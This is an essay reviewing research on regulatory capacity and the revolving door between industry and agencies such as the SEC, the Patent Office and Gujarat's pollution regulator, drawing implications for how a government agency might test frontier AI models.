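An official's skill is harder to measure than his hours. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that the gap between what a company knows and what its regulator knows is fixed. In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) instead treat the gap as something regulators can work to narrow, and allow for differences between regulators. They study the US Food and Drug Administration, whose inspectors visit drug factories. Any such study has to distinguish a skilled inspector from a bad factory, since either can lead to a long list of faults.

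*Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) examines a related problem among California's water regulators. Regional boards, staffed mostly by engineers, geologists and biologists, punish wastewater treatment plants that break the limits in their permits. Plants often receive different penalties for similar violations. The officials may be using their knowledge of what each plant can manage, or they may have different priorities.

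To separate the two, Kang and Silveira modelled 228 plants using violations and penalties from 2000 to 2014. In the model, each plant weighs the cost of complying against the penalties it expects, and officials weigh the harm from pollution against the trouble of imposing penalties. Kang and Silveira then calculated how penalties would change if every plant faced an official with the same, average priorities. The spread of penalties would narrow by only 11 per cent, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no narrowing. Most of the variation in penalties came from differences in the plants' compliance costs.

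They also estimated what would happen if officials had to apply the same scale of penalties to every plant. Violations would fall by about 6 per cent on average, but they would rise at many of the plants that pose a high threat to water quality. Officials who could still tailor penalties could achieve the same average reduction with penalties 2.5 per cent lower, which is a modest return on expertise. The model assumes, without testing, that officials know the range of costs each plant is likely to face, so it estimates the value of letting them use their knowledge, not the value of acquiring it.

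The officials' priorities may matter more. Kang and Silveira simulated a regulator who cares a great deal about clean water and can impose penalties with almost no effort. Violations fell by half, and penalties rose by 77 per cent. They present these changes as an upper limit on the harm from officials who care too little, whether through corruption or lack of dedication. Some of the improvement comes from making penalties easier to impose, which better staffing could partly achieve.

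The same study has a more direct result about capacity, which came from better tools. Californian law set a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious or repeated violation, but only 42 per cent of those from 2000 to 2002 led to a penalty within four years. In 2005 and 2006 the state replaced paper reports, which staff had entered by hand, with a computer system and opened a central office to support enforcement. The chance of a penalty then doubled. The average number of these violations per plant fell from 1.39 to 1.10 a quarter, although the water boards' budget had stayed about the same.

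The boards already had the authority to punish these violations, so paperwork seems to explain at least part of their earlier inaction. The whole state changed systems at once, so Kang and Silveira had no unaffected group for comparison, but they still found increases in compliance and penalties after adjusting for changes in the plants and the weather. The plants' own reports had revealed 95 per cent of recorded violations. The software helped officials act on information they already received, and would have helped less if companies had not been required to send it.

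### Why twice as many inspections achieved little

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) persuaded the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to take part in a randomised experiment, which they describe in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random within that group.

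The experiment raised the usual measures of regulatory activity. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others both to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and the plants improved their compliance only slightly.

The explanation is that the regulator already had a fair idea of which plants to inspect. When officials chose for themselves, half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. They also largely reserved costly punishment for extreme polluters. A random visit usually reached a plant with smaller violations that had little to fear from another citation.

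Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 plants out of 100 are extreme polluters, and that an inspection leads to a clean-up only at one of those 10. The regulator makes 100 visits a year and, using its own judgement, sends 30 of them to the extreme polluters. Another 100 visits, assigned by lottery, would send only 10 more. Doubling the number of inspections would therefore increase the number of useful ones by only a third. The gain might be even smaller, because the extreme polluters were already receiving three visits each, and inspectors may find nothing new on a fourth.

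Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This figure comes from a model they fitted to the experiment, because the experiment did not remove all of the regulator's discretion. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost the plant about half as much as one elsewhere, because fewer of these visits reached the worst offenders.

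According to Duflo and colleagues, the regulator still knew little about plants' pollution, and they calculate that better monitoring would cut emissions. The agency therefore had more to gain from better measurements than from more visits of the same kind. In a separate Gujarat experiment, reported in *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, the same team tried to improve the measurements by using independent auditors.

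Discretion is risky because officials can also use it to avoid inspecting companies they want to protect. The Gujarat results show that, on balance, officials used it to pursue the dirtiest plants, though some may still have shielded a few companies they favored.

A regulator of frontier AI needs skill mainly to decide which dangers to test for, since a model might fail in more ways than anyone has time to check. Deciding which developers to visit takes little skill because there are only a handful of leading ones. More routine tests could have as little effect as the random inspections did if nobody on the staff knew where a serious fault was likely to be.

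### Experts who favour their own field

Danielle Li studied expertise and favouritism together at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and uses committees of scientists to score applications. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area is better able to recognise good work, but may also want the area to receive more money. If such reviewers give these applications high scores, the reason could be either expertise or favouritism.

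Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separates reviewers' expertise from their bias by using the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. She treats reviewers who have cited an applicant's work as knowing the area, and compares applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but a different mix of permanent and temporary members. Her online appendix reports that applicants' quality was statistically similar whatever the mix. Permanent members have more influence on a committee, so if applicants cited by more permanent members do better, that influence is the likely reason.

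The comparison can reveal bias and expertise at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee normally funds 30 per cent of strong applications and 10 per cent of weak ones. When a permanent member comes from the applicant's field, it funds 45 per cent of the strong ones and 15 per cent of the weak ones. The rise of 5 percentage points for weak applications is a sign of bias. But the gap between strong and weak has also grown, from 20 points to 30, so the committee has become better at telling them apart.

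Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. She concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning that they are at least as large. A rule that allowed only impartial reviewers might therefore lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds. In De Chiara and Schwarz's numerical example, a captured expert also serves the public better than an honest but less able official.

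Her result gives some support for hiring people from AI companies, but NIH reviewers favour a field of research, while a former employee of an AI developer might favour one company and might hope to return to it. An undeserved grant also wastes only some money, whereas approving a dangerous model could do far more harm than the regulator's expertise had done good.

Bias can also do harm that Li's main comparison leaves out. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, an article about the research, Li points out that scientists who expect unfair treatment may put less effort into their work and applications. In an American Economic Association article, she makes the similar point that people outside a close-knit field may never try to enter it. A small AI company might react the same way if former employees of its largest rival ran the regulator's tests.

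### Enforcing known standards and writing new ones

These studies give fairly strong support to the hypothesis that capacity improves outcomes where officials enforce existing rules. Outcomes improved when staff had enough time for each case, when supervisors could follow up what they found, and when better tools let officials act on a backlog of reports. Adding visits without choosing them carefully did little. The studies provide much less evidence about the rival hypothesis that capacity mostly changes who captures the rules. None of the inspection experiments measured how often officials hid their findings or whether they were more lenient with a former employer.

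These studies also leave out most of a new AI regulator's work. In Gujarat, California and the savings and loan industry, the rules for companies already existed. An inspector with the right equipment can measure what comes out of a pipe and compare it with the limit in a permit. For frontier AI, officials first have to decide which dangers matter, which tests would reveal them and what result would be unacceptable. Developers know most about which tests and safeguards are practical, so the standards may favor them, as in McCarty's model.

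A bad standard is also harder to notice than a bad inspection. A second inspector can find a breach that the first one missed, but if the standard itself is wrong, every company can pass even when every inspector does the job properly. Something close to this happened with the savings and loans, whose reported capital rose while a more reliable measure of it fell. An official who checked only the reported figure would have been reassured. Only a supervisor with wider judgement could see the danger, and even a good supervisor could only restrain lending that Congress had made legal.

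Whoever writes the rules also decides what happens when the regulator runs out of time. American patent law makes the examiner prove that an application should fail, so rushed examiners grant too many patents. If applicants had to prove that their applications should succeed, a shortage of examiners would instead cause delays and wrongful refusals. An AI law could let developers release a model unless officials find a fault, in which case a shortage of engineers would let more unsafe models through. If the law instead made developers show that a model is safe before releasing it, the shortage would hold back more models that are safe, and companies would have a stronger motive to press for quick approvals.

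Of these studies, Li's comes closest to writing new standards, because the NIH reviewers she studied had to judge new ideas without a fixed limit to check them against. It is also the one that found clear favouritism alongside expertise. Those reviewers are not regulators, so the parallel is loose. Still, the experiments support hiring experts to test models against existing rules more strongly than they support letting the same experts write the rules alone.

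## What career records show about officials who move to and from industry

Some researchers have matched officials' decisions to their career histories, so they can test directly whether the revolving door makes regulators lenient. None of the inspection experiments tracked where officials had worked before or went next.

In Che's model, the prospect of an industry job can make an official either more skilled or more lenient. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call these possibilities the "human capital" and "rent-seeking" hypotheses in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* Officials who later left for industry should have been tougher than their colleagues if companies reward skill, because handling a hard case well shows that skill, and softer if companies reward favours.

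Toughness doesn't always serve the public, though. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, point out that officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated rules. Officials who come from industry may also favour a former employer out of habit or loyalty, even when they aren't seeking a new job.

### Evidence that companies hire for skill

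The SEC's trial lawyers are useful to study because the law firms they face in court are also likely future employers. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 of these lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, brought between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. Because almost all the cases settled, the researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally, rather than by wins.

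On average, the SEC lawyers who left for law firms obtained larger damages in cases that involved damages, but did not differ in how often their cases led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in how much a firm specialised in this work was associated with 28 per cent higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely.

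Able lawyers may both win more and attract better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to adjust for ability, using education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, and the result held. They add that the explanation may not matter much for policy, since the SEC got the tougher outcomes either way.

They also found some signs of favours. Lawyers who later joined the specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington near senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are probably most useful in those settings.

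The SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but never charged, which leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. A lawyer could drop a case as a favour to a future employer's client, and the case would never enter the sample. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found none. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, deHaan concedes that the lawyers may also have picked the cases that were easiest to win.

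Evidence from bank regulation gives weaker support for the skill hypothesis. Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of these workers moved to private jobs when enforcement was severe, whereas fewer should have moved if banks rewarded leniency. More people also joined the regulators at such times.

This test is somewhat naive, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge, because a crackdown gives banks a reason to hire anyone who understands the regulator, including people who had no part in the crackdown. Seru, a co-author, also told Chicago Booth that banks could be hiring the most capable regulators to weaken oversight, though he sees nothing wrong with companies wanting good people. The CVs do show that regulators find it hard to keep staff. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years,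 compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The most educated tended to leave soonest.

Investors seem to value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that a financial firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to its industry, on the day it announced that it had hired one. The rise could reflect the regulators' knowledge or their influence. According to *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio), the same study also found that the firms became less risky afterwards, partly because they did more to manage risk. This result is easier to interpret, and it means that regulators' expertise may still do the public some good after they leave.

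### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent Office. Many examiners leave to join the law firms that file patent applications, which pay much more. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications almost at random, so examiners could not simply choose easy cases from firms they liked.

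Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower figures come from comparing how the same examiner treated different firms, adjusting for each firm's overall success rate. The time pressure that Frakes and Wasserman identified can't easily explain the gap, because a rushed examiner should be lenient with everyone.

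Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that patent examiners might have hoped to join but didn't, because an examiner might have come to admire a firm for its good patent applications and sought a job there for that reason. Examiners who later joined a firm were also lenient towards other firms in its postcode, by at least half as much as towards the firm itself. They also favoured firms near their old university, where graduates often look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

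The timing also suggests that job prospects were the reason for the leniency. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years when private hiring was strong, compared with 7.4 points when it was weak.

The favoured patents were worse, or at least less influential, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often. Examiners also narrowed them less. They normally make an applicant add about 65 words of qualifying language to the shortest independent claim, which limits what the patent covers, but they required about 12 to 14 fewer words from their future employers.

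Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job. Neither this explanation nor De Chiara and Schwarz's model requires anyone to have struck a bargain.

But the patents granted by examiners who left received roughly 6 to 9 per cent more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from this, but one reading is that these examiners made better decisions except where a possible employer was involved. Emery and Faccio report that Elisabeth Kempf found something similar among 245 credit analysts at the ratings agency Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, yet an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

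### Ties to a former employer

Officials can also favour companies connected with their past. Most of the accountants who review companies' financial statements for the SEC previously worked for one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most public companies. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) examined more than 19,000 of these reviews and called a reviewer "connected" if her former employer had audited the company under review.

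To separate lenient reviewers from companies with clean accounts, the study used statements containing errors that companies later had to correct. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, the McCombs School of Business' summary of the version published in The Accounting Review, reports that teams without a connected reviewer caught the error 32 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 19 per cent for teams with one, depending on team size. The earlier working paper put the reduction at about 30 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

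Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. When they did ask, the company was less likely to correct the error. Toynbee suspects the bias is unconscious, which would make it closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to a bargain, especially because the tie was indirect. The reviewers were checking a client of their former employer, and the error could embarrass former colleagues.

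The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. It was also weaker among reviewers who had held another job between the accounting firm and the SEC. The SEC already seems to keep new reviewers away from these companies, but only briefly. Reviewers had a 3 per cent chance of being assigned one in their first year and 25 per cent in their second.

deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. Their sample was small, and they compared lawyers by general background. Kubic and colleagues looked for ties to the particular company under review, which is where favouritism should be easiest to find.

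### Company executives and agency heads

Emery and Faccio examined the careers of about 420,000 people in senior positions at 12,869 American firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one former federal executive agency employee in such a position. Firms appointed more of an agency's former officials around the time its rules became more restrictive for those firms, which suggests that they wanted knowledge of the rules or contacts at the agency.

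Emery and Faccio also found that after hiring someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, a firm was 74 to 87 per cent more likely to win a contract from that agency in a given year than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring people who had been out of government for longer brought no such increase. Emery and Faccio attribute the benefit mainly to current knowledge, in which they include personal connections. Taxpayers paid more as a result, because firms became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts and obtained price increases that were 24 per cent larger. The extra renegotiation was concentrated in simple contracts, so complexity probably does not explain it.

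Agency heads show a different pattern. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang studied the careers of people who ran 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. An April 2024 draft of their paper, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, puts the number of agency heads at roughly 500 in its introduction and 1,338 in its data description. About 69 per cent had worked in the private sector before running an agency, and 64 per cent went there afterwards.

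Agencies took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year under heads with private-sector careers than under other heads. They also issued more rules that added regulation, but not more that removed it. These findings are hard to reconcile with a simple account of capture. But the rules were also more likely to be complicated, by the draft's count of words and conditions, and complicated rules make a former official's knowledge more valuable. More enforcement actions also don't necessarily mean better enforcement, and some of the cases may have started under the previous head.

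### Restrictions on later jobs

Governments often respond to the revolving door with a "cooling-off" period, which in the United States usually restricts what former officials do in a new job rather than whether they can take it. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains that federal law mainly limits lobbying and other attempts to influence current officials, apart from narrow rules for procurement officials and bank examiners.

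One of these restrictions created an unusually good natural experiment because it applies only to senior officials whose base pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. These officials may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll records covering 22 million federal employees and found salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that about half the staff at these agencies responded to the rule, giving up roughly $6,400 in salary to avoid it. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that congressional staff did much the same when they faced a similar threshold.

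The rule did not cover the SEC until after 2013, and the cluster at the SEC appeared only once the rule applied. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had worsened, then increased their enforcement activity compared with those below it, which suggests that the prospect of industry jobs had been holding them back.

deHaan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite at the same agency. The periods differ, but so do the measures. deHaan and colleagues examined how hard lawyers pressed cases that the SEC had already filed, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues could also detect a change in how much enforcement lawyers undertook. A lawyer who wants to join a private firm might start fewer cases and fight harder in those she does start.

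A longer ban might achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted a model to their results and estimated that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.2 per cent. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their pay under the threshold, and a stricter rule would give them more reason to do so. The researchers suggest that better internal controls at the agencies might do more.

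State revolving-door laws have had mixed effects on electricity prices. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied laws that American states adopted at different times between 1960 and 1996. If electricity companies had been using job offers to persuade officials to set higher prices, the laws should have lowered prices. Household and commercial prices did not change. Industrial prices fell 5 to 9 per cent below their previous trend for about four years, then returned to it.

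The laws did affect careers. Law and Long had usable records for 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by their state from later working on their old cases served about three years less than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. Yet the restrictions had no lasting effect on prices. Job offers may never have had much influence on prices, or the companies may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Law and Long also point out that profit margins were thin, so regulators eventually had to let companies pass on higher costs.

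Restrictions on moving to industry have had more encouraging results in insurance regulation. Emery and Faccio describe a 2020 study by Tenekedjieva, who found that 38 per cent of state insurance commissioners went on to work in the industry, and that those who did had been lenient in overseeing insurers' finances. Laws that limited such moves led to stricter oversight. Insurance may differ from electricity because a commissioner can ignore an insurer's weak balance sheet for years without the public noticing, whereas everyone sees their electricity bill.

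Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency, while deHaan and colleagues mostly found toughness. Both teams share De Chiara and Schwarz's concern that a ban on industry jobs would make good officials harder to recruit.

### Why officials are tough in some jobs and lenient in others

In October 2025 the legal scholar Asaf Eckstein and two students, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo, argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the revolving door is several practices, whose effects depend on the agency, the official's seniority, the sector, the later job, and the time between the two jobs. Their data cover 6,430 directors and executives of the largest American companies, of whom 495 had worked in government. Only 128 of those 495 had stayed in the same sector. The data show who moved but not how they had regulated, so the evidence that these factors matter comes mostly from studies like those above.

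How the prospect of an industry job affects officials seems to depend a good deal on their task. A trial lawyer at the SEC works in public against an opponent who may later want to hire her. The other side's lawyers can see whether she is good, and her colleagues and the judge may notice if she deliberately lets them win. Cox and Thomas (2019) add in *Revolving Elites* that SEC staff work closely together and that several levels of management review their work.

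A patent examiner works mostly alone. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp, since supervisors are busy and have targets to meet. Every letter to the applicant's law firm carries the examiner's name, so the firm knows who granted the patent, but hardly anyone else has reason to check. A bad patent benefits one applicant, while the harm is spread across everyone who might have used the idea.

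Reviewing company accounts falls between the two. SEC reviewers work in teams, yet the ties that Kubic and colleagues identified still mattered. Team members may catch a bad decision more easily than an omission, because a question that nobody asks leaves them nothing to correct.

This explanation fits the findings, but nobody has tested it by making the same task more or less visible. The studies also measured different things. deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough officials were overall, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how officials treated one firm compared with others. An official could be tougher than her colleagues in general and still be lenient toward the firm she hopes to join, as Kempf's credit analysts seem to have been.

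### What this implies for frontier AI

No study yet measures how past or future industry jobs affect decisions in AI agencies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) predicts that AI will be especially prone to capture because of fast innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, tracks AI companies that have hired senior officials from the Biden administration, but a list of hires can't show whether any of those officials had been lenient.

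If the patterns from other agencies carry over, favouritism could do more harm in AI oversight because there are so few leading developers. Kempf told Chicago Booth that the revolving door may do more good than harm, partly because the analysts she studied seldom rated the bank they were about to join. A government AI tester would often examine a company she might want to work for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled tester normally finds 80 per cent of serious faults but only 60 per cent at a possible employer, while a less skilled colleague with no industry ambitions finds 65 per cent everywhere. If possible employers make up a tenth of the work, the skilled tester finds 78 per cent overall and is clearly the better hire. If they make up four-fifths of it, she finds 64 per cent, slightly less than her colleague.

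The pay gap may add to the temptation. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, an official's outside salary makes no difference, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues found salaries clustered below the threshold mainly at agencies that deal with high-paying industries. When Tabakovic and Wollmann revised their study in 2024, a patent examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and a new patent attorney earned up to $160,000. Leading AI developers can offer far larger increases. But a large salary also gives a tester more reason to prove her skill, so its effect depends on what developers reward.

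If an agency never publishes its results, a tester can't build a public reputation by finding a dangerous fault, and outsiders can't notice that she missed one. This makes her position more like a patent examiner's than a trial lawyer's. But the developer will see her report, and developers need employees who can break their models. A tester might therefore work hard to find faults but understate how serious they are. Her judgements of severity deserve a closer check than her search for faults, because a developer has little reason to reward strictness about severity.

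Kubic and colleagues' results suggest keeping new recruits away from companies linked to their old employer for a cooling-off period of several years. An AI agency that did this might be unable to use their most valuable knowledge until much of it was out of date. Adding an unconnected colleague to the team may not be enough, since the SEC teams with a connected reviewer did worse as teams. Having a separate group repeat some of the tests would be safer, if the agency had enough staff.

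The usual American restriction on people leaving the agency would stop a former tester from lobbying old colleagues for a while. It would still let the tester advise a developer behind the scenes on how to pass the agency's tests, which is an important risk. Emery and Faccio found that firms gained contracts only by hiring recent officials, which suggests that such inside knowledge loses value within a couple of years. An agency that changes its tests often could shorten that period without restricting anyone's career.

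An AI agency could also collect the missing evidence. It could assign testers to models by lottery, record their past employers and later jobs, and check which testers had missed faults found after release. Kubic and colleagues used corrected accounts in a similar way. With so few testers and developers, gathering enough cases would take years. The agency would also have to distinguish career moves from political departures, such as the removal of CAISI's director in April 2026.

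## What rulemaking documents and interviews show about who shapes the rules

Career records show how officials treat companies when applying existing rules. To find out who shaped the rules themselves, researchers usually start by comparing texts, such as a lobby group's draft with the law a legislature passed, or a company's comments with the rule an agency issued. Interviews can cover some of what was never written down.

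### Legislatures that borrow their bills

American state legislatures offer the clearest test of whether lawmakers with few resources defer to outside groups, because some have professional staff and others have almost none. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied which legislatures pass laws drafted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Companies and mostly Republican legislators meet in ALEC's task forces to write model bills. ALEC also supplies research and expert witnesses, but it makes no campaign donations, so donations can't easily explain its success.

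An internal ALEC scorecard listed 231 state laws from 1995 that drew on the group's bills. Hertel-Fernandez compared the states' totals with several measures of legislative resources. One, from a survey of legislators, was how much time they spent on campaigning, casework and other constituency business relative to policy. Another was the legislature's spending per member, excluding salaries. He also used an index of "professionalism" that combines salaries, spending and session length.

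The median state passed three ALEC bills that year. Hertel-Fernandez estimates that a state would pass 14 if its legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two if they spent the most. Ideology seems to have mattered less, with eight bills predicted for the most conservative state and three for the most liberal. A fairly large rise on the professionalism index (one standard deviation) went with nearly two fewer bills.

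He found a similar pattern among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Committee chairs and vice-chairs usually have more staff than other members, so he used these posts as a rough measure of resources. ALEC bills made up about 17 per cent of the bills sponsored by legislators with no such post, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more. He compared legislators within the same state, which rules out many differences between states. But committee chairs are also more senior and may have more ideas of their own.

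Hertel-Fernandez argues that low capacity matters most where legislators already sympathise with business, but his evidence for this is weaker. His model predicts a gap between the most and least professional legislatures of 11 bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. However, the model multiplies effects together, so it would predict a larger gap wherever ALEC was already popular. The term for an extra effect of combining low capacity with conservatism is close to zero.

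He also acknowledges that the scorecard covers only one year and that the results are correlations, because legislatures' resources did not vary at random. Many legislators who used ALEC's bills probably wanted such laws anyway, and ALEC only saved them the drafting. Deference is easier to see in a remark by Patrick Hope, a Democratic delegate in Virginia, about fellow progressives who had sponsored ALEC bills. He said they had no staff and heard only one side, and "we don't know what we don't know".

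The political scientist Lynda Powell, whom Hertel-Fernandez cites, argues the reverse, that interest groups have more sway in professional legislatures because a seat there is worth more and campaigns for it cost more. Both views could be right about different channels of influence. A legislator with enough staff may not need a lobbyist's draft but may still need the lobbyist's money for an expensive campaign. This is close to the hypothesis that capacity changes how industry gets its way.

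The practice is common. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators based 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones on those proposals.

### Copied text and staff budgets

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, measured copying more directly. They collected nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014, and compared each law with those of states that had acted earlier. Their measure, cosine similarity, is also used to detect plagiarism. If *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are the number of times that word *i* appears in each text, the score is:

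Σ*AᵢBᵢ* / (√Σ*Aᵢ*² × √Σ*Bᵢ*²)

If one text consists of "infant" three times and "hospital" four times, and another consists of "infant" four times and "hospital" three times, their score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, or 96 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 100. Word order makes no difference. Indiana's 2000 law on the safe surrender of unwanted infants scored 71.2 against the 1999 Texas law. Indiana had copied whole passages but set a lower age limit and protected the identity of the person leaving the child.

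Less professional legislatures copied more. The predicted copying score was about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least. With another index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. Staff budgets looked like the main reason. Each additional $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score 3.9 points lower, after adjusting for session length and salary. When Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis with a method better suited to their data, the estimate for staff spending was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

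They measured copying from other states, which need not favour business. But half of their 12 policies had a model bill from an interest group, and a state can copy a lobby group's text by copying another state's law. Jansa and Garrett, writing for the LSE in 2015, found that on two issues legislators tended to work from interest groups' models rather than from other states' laws.

Copying can also produce a harmful rule, or at least a worse one. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Jansa told Route Fifty, in *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), that copying was associated with about a 12 per cent reduction in success at registering organ donors. He added that a state with a copied policy still gets most of the benefit, so copying may be better than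 inaction.

*Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) extended the earlier work to 18 policies. Legislatures with few resources still rewrote bills less on average, but they rewrote complex bills about as much as well-resourced legislatures did. This counts against the prediction that legislatures with few resources will copy bills on the subjects they find hardest to understand, such as AI. But a legislature can rewrite a technical bill without checking its technical claims, and a lobbyist can help with the rewriting.

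### What agencies do with comments

Federal agencies have far more specialists than state legislatures. If expertise protected agencies from industry influence, business comments on their proposed rules should be no more successful than other comments.

Early studies found little sign that commenters influenced final rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), a separate study of 40 rules, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, but that attention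 from the president made no such difference.

Agencies often change rules after receiving comments, but many of the changes are small. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance.

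Agencies also cite comments without following them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to officials wanting a record that will survive in court, since a judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A long discussion of a company's comment may therefore be a sign that the agency expects the company to sue.

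*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines comments from members of Congress on SEC rules between 2010 and 2022. The SEC cited the better comments more often and gave no extra weight to committee chairs or members of the majority party. It is encouraging that an expert agency rewarded quality over power, but Kinnard counted citations, and Love's evidence suggests that cited comments often don't change the rule.

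Comments may not be the main reason that rules change. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split proposed US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into separate obligations and matched each of 786,197 comments to the obligations it discussed. Most revisions between the proposed and final rules were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

Comments may still influence a rule even if most revisions are to obligations that nobody mentioned. In an invented example, a rule has 100 obligations and commenters address 30 of them. The agency revises 10 of those 30 (33 per cent) and 14 of the other 70 (20 per cent), so the obligations that drew comments are more likely to be revised. Comments don't explain the 14 revisions to obligations that nobody mentioned. The agency's own staff might have had second thoughts, or somebody might have spoken to them in private.

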